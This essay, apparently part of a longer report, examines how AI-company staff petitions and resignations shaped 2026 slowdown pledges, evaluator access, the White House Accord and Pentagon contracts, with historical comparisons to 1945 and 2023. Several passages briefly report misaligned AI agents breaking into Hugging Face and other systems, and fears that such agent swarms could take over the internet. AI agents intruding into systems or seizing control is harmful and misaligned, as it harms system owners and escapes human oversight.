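Pachocki's post also makes Altman's remarks to staff look less like a response to Coxon. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that he hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted by Ghaffary and Metz in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*). According to The Irish Times, Altman told staff nearly the same thing, that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Altman had also talked to White House officials about pacing in July. The staff meeting may even have come before the resignation, since the press reports place it in the same week without naming the day.

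It is harder to tell whether Coxon's resignation influenced Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. He didn't give Coxon's resignation as a reason, but this is weak evidence that it had no influence, since a chief executive has little incentive to credit a critic who has just quit.

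Coxon had asked for a slowdown shared between companies, and Amodei's essay proposed one. Coxon called it "a substantial step" in his interview with ABC News (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). But the petition and Pachocki had already asked for much the same thing. The only measure Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Coxon had not made this a central demand, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been building a system of outside evaluators since 2025. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

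Altman's promise of access has a more obvious cause. He made it in a reply to Amodei's essay, calling the commitment "a great idea" and saying OpenAI would do the same. Any effect Coxon had on Altman's promise therefore came through Amodei. The promise, at least, is also a fairly good example of the Race to the Top.

Sharma was more senior than Coxon, left the same company and gave an equally grave warning, but no chief executive called for a slowdown the week he resigned. The Hugging Face break-in, the petition and a summer of rapid progress came between the two resignations. Coxon told ABC News that he had not expected a big response and attributed it to "the moment being ripe". The date of Amodei's first draft would help show how much Coxon's resignation mattered. If Amodei had written most of the essay before 8 September, the resignation affected its timing at most.

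Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. A reputation for caution may well attract both investors and staff, but a chief executive also takes a risk by telling investors he means to slow his product down.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee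 all of it.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a move away from the growing calls for regulation. Trump had also rejected a slowdown, and none of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, so it did not grant Coxon's main request. Its wording on models that hack into other systems closely matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, and those incidents explain the wording better than any resignation does. Coxon's post drew Congress's attention, which may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive to the White House and the companies, but there is no direct evidence of this.

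### Which promises the companies had kept by December

| Promise | State in early December 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside evaluators with employee-like access | Largely kept since October, with some subjects off limits | Written terms, plus office space, equipment and staff time |
| OpenAI: the same | Partly kept since November, with narrower access | Written terms and some resources |
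| Anthropic: slower development | One training run delayed by at least six weeks, by its own account | Action |
| OpenAI: slower development alongside rivals | No joint slowdown announced | Statement |
| Accord signatories: internal team and external auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary written commitment |
| Accord signatories: minimum standards for internal controls | Due by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary written commitment |

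Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best-documented change. Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company and gave up any veto over what they publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish, and SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, still needs Anthropic's approval.

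Days before these terms were announced, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published a list of conditions that included private interviews with staff. METR probably deserves some of the credit for the right to publish. It had leverage because a company that has promised independent evaluators needs a credible one to agree.

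OpenAI's version is weaker. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Transluce, another of the four assessors, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but noted that OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator, which is much easier to provide than an outsider with an employee's access. thezvi later concluded that neither company had fully delivered what it promised, since Anthropic's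 exclusions also leave METR with less access than an employee would have.

Anthropic was the only company to act on the pace of development after Coxon's resignation. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said it was using the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if the work was not ready. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that reproduces his post, adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had also barred each new frontier model from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given that leading American companies are rarely more than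 a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case for discounting the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and the company itself decides when the safety work is finished and which research counts as safety and so escapes the 14-day rule. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with one major release ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But its share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay probably happened. METR's staff are well placed to confirm the dates, if Anthropic allows them to publish the answer.

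Anthropic said that no particular incident had triggered the delay. The purpose stated in the prospectus was to protect the model from theft, which had not been Coxon's main complaint. The company had also shown more restraint earlier in the year without a viral resignation. By Amodei's account, it held back its Mythos model from February to June, starting before Coxon arrived, and gave up much of a lead of several months.

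Rivals did not visibly follow. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Releases are an imperfect guide to whether a company has slowed training, because it can ship models it has already trained while delaying the next one. Even so, by early December there had only been statements about the shared slowdown that Coxon had asked for, and no company had announced a joint limit on training. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared that agreeing to slow down together would breach antitrust law.

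## Staff petitions against military work

Staff petitions have ended at least one military contract, Google's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018. But the weapons pledge Google adopted that summer lasted less than seven years. When employees of Google and OpenAI petitioned again in 2026, both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon, although OpenAI tightened its terms within days.

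### The Chicago scientists in 1945

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago stayed and objected through official channels, whereas Joseph Rotblat had left the project in silence. In June 1945 seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report for the government. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long. They thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome its head start, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb four years later. They wrote that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. Even if no agreement was possible, they thought the United States should wait,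 because using the bomb would start an arms race before the country had built up a stockpile.

The report came too late, as the committee advising President Truman on the bomb had already concluded on 1 June that the country should use it as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Four senior physicists who advised that committee then considered a demonstration, but could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008).

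One of the four, Arthur Compton, oversaw the Chicago work, and in July he asked for a poll of the scientists there. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from a staff of about 250:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
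| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite this result. About 83% chose an option that included a demonstration. But one of those options, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean dropping the bomb on a military target. If it did, 61% accepted using the bomb in Japan straight away. Section chiefs also chose which of their staff to ask.

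Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, collected signatures for *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Of the 70 signatories, 20 had "junior" or "research assistant" in their job titles. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the petition classified and made sure Truman did not see it, according to WGBH. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the job titles, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

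The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The scientists had made a precise request but had almost no leverage. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its share of the work, so a strike there would not have delayed the bomb. Secrecy rules stopped the scientists from appealing to the public, and they relied on the officials they were opposing to deliver their petition.

They did much better after the war, when they could speak openly. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run atomic research. Scientists from Chicago and the project's other sites formed a federation and lobbied Congress against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, instead put a commission of five civilians in charge, and a civilian agency has overseen the production of American nuclear weapons ever since. The scientists share the credit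 with Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, and with Truman, who came to favour civilian control. The Act did not slow the arms race that Franck's committee had feared, and the commission built thousands of bombs.

### Project Maven

Unlike the Chicago scientists, Google's employees could talk to reporters and withhold work that their employer still needed. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, put the contract at $9 million. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel it and to promise publicly that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so nearly 5% signed. According to press reports, about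 a dozen employees resigned. One was the engineer Laura Nolan.

Nine influential software engineers at Google may have mattered as much as the petition. They refused to build an "air gap", which would physically separate machines holding government data from Google's other machines. Google needed it to compete for secret government work. Boag and colleagues write that managers did not want to alienate these engineers or work around them, and that without the air gap Google would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft. Many people saw Maven as a trial run for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion.

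In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Staff had therefore won their first demand, with a delay, and part of their second. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) notes that Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI that October.

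Staff deserve most of the credit for Google's decision to leave Project Maven. Google had defended the contract, no regulator or customer had asked it to leave, and its decision closely matched the petition's request. Bad publicity helped, but much of it was about the protest. The protest had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued the project with other contractors.

### The end of the weapons pledge

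Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. In a company blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

The pledge had been narrower than many staff wanted. It ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so it allowed many general-purpose products. In 2021, with the pledge in force, Google agreed to a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Google supplies AI tools under this contract to Israel's military and to leading weapons manufacturers. The pledge might also have allowed Google's 2026 agreement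 with the Pentagon, since the principal purpose of a chatbot is not to hurt anyone. Removing the pledge still mattered, because staff could no longer hold managers to a published promise.

Google also became a harder place to organise. Laura Nolan told Fortune that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Alphabet's workforce had more than doubled by 2025, so at least half of its employees had not been there for the Maven protest. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, adds that technology companies have retaliated more against activists and have signed contracts that forbid cancellation in response to pressure from workers. Such a clause makes protesting after the contract is signed much less useful.

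### The letters of February 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's management refused, putting a $200 million contract at risk. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and staff at both companies tried to stop their employers from accepting what Anthropic had turned down.

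More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

A second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came from employees of both Google and OpenAI. It said that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if staff did not know where their counterparts stood (quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*). A company that expects its rival to give in has less reason to refuse, because it would lose the contract without preventing the work. By showing each company that its rival's staff also objected, the signatories hoped to make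 refusal safer for both.

On Friday 27 February, the letter had 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI (Lee, 2026). A day later, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) put the totals at 573 and 93. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gave the highest figure, "almost a thousand". No exact final count has appeared. Even 1,000 signatories from Google alone would have been only about 0.5% of its roughly 187,000 employees, a tenth of the share that signed the Maven petition. The share must have been higher among people who build AI models, but nobody has published it.

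### What OpenAI and Google agreed

OpenAI reached its agreement on the same Friday. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", with some restrictions. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) One restriction barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that this seemed to leave the Pentagon free to analyse location records and browsing histories bought from data brokers.

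On Monday 2 March OpenAI published new language that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. In a message to staff that day, Sam Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported.

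The terms changed soon after staff objected, but staff were only one source of pressure. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT, and Altman was answering questions from the public on X. The most distinctive change, the mention of bought data, addressed a gap that outside critics had found in the contract, whereas the joint letter had asked more generally for no mass surveillance. Altman had also told staff before signing that he wanted the limits Anthropic was seeking. Staff probably made the issue more urgent for him, but the change would have been fairly likely without them.

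The new language may also achieve less than it seems to, because it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. The outcome of a dispute could therefore depend on what officials intended. The unchanged weapons clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, which is weaker than the limit requested in the letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left the company because of the agreement.

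Google signed two months later, on looser terms. When news of the talks leaked in April, more than 560 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking Google to refuse all classified work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that more than 20 of them were directors, vice presidents or senior researchers. The employees argued that on networks cut off from the internet, the military could use Google's models in harmful ways without Google staff knowing. The letter later drew about a thousand signatures, but Google went ahead within days and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

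| | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Says the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Models may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Same "should not" wording as for surveillance |
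| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

Experts told Nolan that Google's "should not" wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract contained some guarantee on surveillance but warned that unpublished parts might undermine it. The April letter won no concessions. In February, however, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. Staff who sat on the review or argued with it may have influenced the decision, but the reasons are not public.

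Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. DeepMind's London staff then turned to unions, which applied in November for a formal ballot. Among other things, the staff wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let people refuse projects on moral grounds. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, had found the same sequence at other technology companies, where protests over social issues made labour organising more likely six months to a year later, partly because they brought the protesters into conflict with management.

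A few people left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement. She took sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned or were preparing to. Google has not changed the agreement.

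### How often protests succeed

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often staff protests work. Belfield reviewed activism in AI from 2013 to 2019 and found several successes besides Maven. In April 2018, for example, 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected one of its centres of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon said it would not work on such weapons. That November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Belfield attributed the successes to a shared culture and a shortage of people with AI skills, and warned that both might fade as universities trained more people in AI.

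Belfield chose these examples to illustrate an argument and did not try to count failures. Boag and colleagues object that Belfield relies on a few prominent employee protests, which do not explain why some campaigns fail. Yet the three campaigns they describe in detail all succeeded. In one, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. Several large companies made similar promises, and the first Trump administration never pursued the registry. It may have had legal or political reasons, so the pledge is weaker evidence of staff influence than the Maven campaign.

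Boag and colleagues used an archive of about 500 protests by technology workers. Its creators searched news databases, mostly of English-language publications, for words such as "employee" close to words such as "petition" or "strike", so protests that were never reported are largely missing. The archive belongs to Collective Action in Tech, a project that aims to build workers' power against the industry and so has some reason to draw attention to victories. Two of the people behind it, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, studied 25 publicly reported cases from the American AI industry between 2010 and 2020. They explain how staff turn to collective action when they disagree with their managers about whether something is harmful or what to do about it. All 25 disputes had become public protests, so we can't tell from these cases how often staff get their way without a public protest.

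Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153 up to March 2025. Petitions and similar internal protests accounted for 33, and anonymous leaks for another 33. Only 22 of the 153 concerned war or the Palestinians. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla writes that successes have become rarer, which fits the events of 2026, but gives examples rather than a success rate. Abdalla also argues for more radical tactics, and the case for them is stronger if moderate tactics have stopped working.

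News coverage can greatly exaggerate how often petitions succeed. Suppose staff start 100 petitions and 10 succeed. If newspapers report 8 of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures, an archive of their stories will show a success rate of 31% instead of 10%. When managers quietly drop a plan to avoid a protest, the archive misses it and so understates staff influence. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need a list of a company's proposed military contracts, including abandoned ones, that records which ones staff opposed.

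### What separated the wins from the losses

Google's agreement of April 2026 amended one worth $200 million, far more than Maven's $9 million, but this was still only about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so the size of the contract explains little by itself. The risk of being punished for offending the government had changed much more. Google left Maven in 2018 without any serious punishment. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products, which Anthropic challenged in court. Managers at Google could see that they might also be punished for refusing.

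Staff evidently need more than a clear demand to win. "Refuse all classified work" was as clear as "cancel the Maven contract", but it was a much bigger request because it would have closed off a whole line of business.

Staff with scarce skills seem to have the most influence when a contract depends on those skills. In 2018 Google needed particular engineers to build the air gap, and they refused. A general-purpose model like Gemini already exists when the Pentagon asks for it, so nobody has to agree to build a weapon. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people. The researcher and Laura Nolan both thought that job cuts and automation had further weakened the staff's position. But Google has promised to adjust its safety filters on request, which requires staff to do the work. If the few people who understand the filters refused, they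 would be in much the same position as the nine engineers who refused in 2018.

Publicity probably explains some of the difference between OpenAI and Google in 2026. OpenAI signed just as Anthropic was being punished, and customers could protest by cancelling ChatGPT. By late April the story was familiar, and the DeepMind researcher said Google had told its staff so little that many did not know an agreement existed.

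Rival suppliers weaken a petition because the military can get the technology elsewhere and managers can argue that refusing would achieve nothing. Google could point to OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for its classified networks. "We Will Not Be Divided" was a sensible attempt to deal with this problem, but its signatories only said they hoped their leaders would stand together. By contrast, the researchers who boycotted KAIST had said what they would do if the university carried on.

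## When a large share of staff acts together: OpenAI in 2023 and the 2026 petition on pace

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking for government help with pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but the White House did not take up the request. The petition probably changed what people in the industry would say in public more than what any company did.

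### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Investors could own a stake in that business, but like employees, they had to accept that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first" (Fortune, 2023). Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

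On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and Brockman quit. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, three senior researchers left the same day in solidarity. One was Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist.

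By Sunday evening the board had chosen its second interim chief executive in three days. Just before midnight, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory (Fortune, 2023).

On Monday, staff sent the four remaining directors an open letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. The signatories included Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, who had helped to remove Altman and now regretted it.

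Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Helen Toner left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

### Why the threat worked

A threat to resign is usually weakened by the prospect of staff having to look for jobs separately. Microsoft's offer strengthened the threat at OpenAI because more than 700 people could leave together and keep working with the same colleagues. The letter also strengthened the offer, since without the staff Microsoft would have gained only two executives and a few researchers.

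Many employees also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. They were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without him, but South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would return, though it had not yet sent the money. Loyalty to Altman and the wish to sell therefore both gave employees a reason to sign. To separate the two motives, someone would have to check whether recent recruits with nothing to sell signed as readily as people with valuable shares.

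The threat was partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises a Business Insider report that employees did not want to join Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. Wccftech adds that Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and that one employee doubted it would make up for lost equity. The number who would have left is unknown and was probably well below 747. But the directors could not know it either, and if they had wrongly assumed that most would stay, they might have lost almost all the company's staff.

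Testimony from 2026 supports this explanation. Several people involved in the dismissal gave evidence that spring, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company and Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Most cases of staff pressure lack a sworn account of motive from one of the people who had to decide. But this account comes from one of four directors, more than two years after the event.

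The letter passes the influence test more clearly than any other case at an AI company. Staff made a precise demand, had enormous leverage and got nearly all of what they asked for. Altman still runs OpenAI three years later. Microsoft and other investors also wanted him back, and some investors had considered legal action. But Microsoft's offer was dangerous to the board because the staff might have taken it.

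### Thresholds and peer pressure

Nearly all employees signed the letter, but that doesn't show that nearly all of them agreed with it. Some felt pressured to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of press interviews, although nobody has established how many.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that helps explain how such letters grow. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten engineers are considering a letter. The first will sign whatever happens, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine, so all ten sign.

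If the second engineer is instead slightly more cautious and also needs two signatures before she adds hers, the first engineer signs and nobody follows. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, but one produces a unanimous letter and the other a single signature. A failed petition is therefore poor evidence that staff are content.

Each signature makes the next less risky, mainly because a company can punish one person more easily than a crowd. At OpenAI, the pressure to sign also grew because jobs and shares there became worth less as more colleagues seemed ready to leave. Refusing became conspicuous too, since by Monday night only 23 people had not signed. The first few dozen signatures are therefore much better evidence of conviction than the last few hundred.

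### Staff power against oversight

Staff pressure succeeded at OpenAI in 2023, and it removed three of the four people whose job was to restrain the company. This complicates the hope that staff will make AI companies safer.

Those directors had serious complaints. Toner testified that they acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year. It also reported that Murati, who had signed the staff letter, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

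At least one complaint concerned safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the journalist Keach Hagey's book, says Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with him, but Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit and did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

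Most employees knew little of this when they signed. The board had explained the dismissal in one vague sentence, without examples, so employees could not tell whether it was justified or part of a power struggle. Their letter complained about the process and alleged that directors had told the company's leaders that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. If this defence is right, staff were rejecting an unexplained decision and might have accepted it with evidence. The directors may have had reasons for silence, such as protecting executives who had complained in confidence, but their silence left Altman's supporters to explain the dismissal.

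That is a good defence of the anger on Monday but a weaker one of the demand, because staff could have asked for the evidence, or for an independent inquiry, before insisting that the whole board resign. The new board later commissioned a review by a law firm. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, but no conduct that required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

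A future board that wanted to stop a dangerous release could face the same threat, particularly if its decision endangered a share sale. Besides having legal authority over the chief executive, the directors would need to persuade a good part of the staff within a day or two.

### What the 2026 petition asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It also says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

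The statement does not specify those tools. One would presumably be a way to check that a rival had stopped a training run. The signatories wanted the means to slow AI down later and did not ask anyone to do so now.

| | OpenAI letter, November 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Reinstate Altman and Brockman; all directors resign | Support international work on tools for pacing |
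| Target | Four directors of one company | The US government |
| Threat | Leave for Microsoft | None |
| Share who signed | 97% of one company | Roughly 2% to 10% at each of three companies |
| Senior staff | Most top executives signed | At least two chief executives and several chief scientists signed |

The number of signatories rose quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, recorded 1,134, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) gave 1,224 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

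thezvi also reproduced estimates by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening. Trask found 546 signatures at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%). He took the staff totals from LinkedIn, where some people still list employers they have left and others have no profile. If Anthropic had 4,500 employees rather than LinkedIn's 5,567, its share would be 12%. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in comments.

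The Google figure is the least reliable because the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company, while the total of 10,219 employees covers only Google DeepMind. DeepMind's true share is therefore probably below 1.9%, and the share across Google's parent company is about 0.1%.

The staff totals behind these percentages include sales, legal and other employees, so they don't show what share of researchers signed, or how many junior researchers did. The list gives some job titles but no years of experience, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

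### Influence from below when leaders agree

If a company endorses its own employees' petition, the employees may have persuaded it, or it may have found them useful. There is some evidence for each reading of "Pacing the Frontier". Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* notes that Bloomberg had earlier reported employees circulating the petition. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

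Company leaders also signed the petition, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it.

Staff influence leaders only if the leaders take a position they would not otherwise have taken. Anthropic's endorsement of the petition does not meet that standard, because the company had already called in June for the world to have an option to slow or pause AI. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its endorsement said that the world would need to pace AI at some point, and Altman said much the same in an interview that week. The petition's early drafts, which nobody has published, would help to show whether staff influenced OpenAI's leaders. They did if employees wrote the request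 and executives resisted it at first, but the influence came from above if OpenAI's policy staff weakened a stronger draft.

Signatures from Google and Meta are better evidence of independent conviction, since neither company endorsed the petition. Google gave Metz and Ghaffary a general statement about developing AI safely. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment. One Google employee, Swante Scholz, wrote beside his signature that he worried his own company was feeding a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

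In Granovetter's terms, a chief executive who signs first lowers almost everybody's threshold. More people then sign, but each signature is weaker evidence of courage. The chief executive's signature could even make it awkward to refuse. Still, no reports of pressure to sign have emerged, unlike in 2023, and about 90% of Anthropic's employees did not sign.

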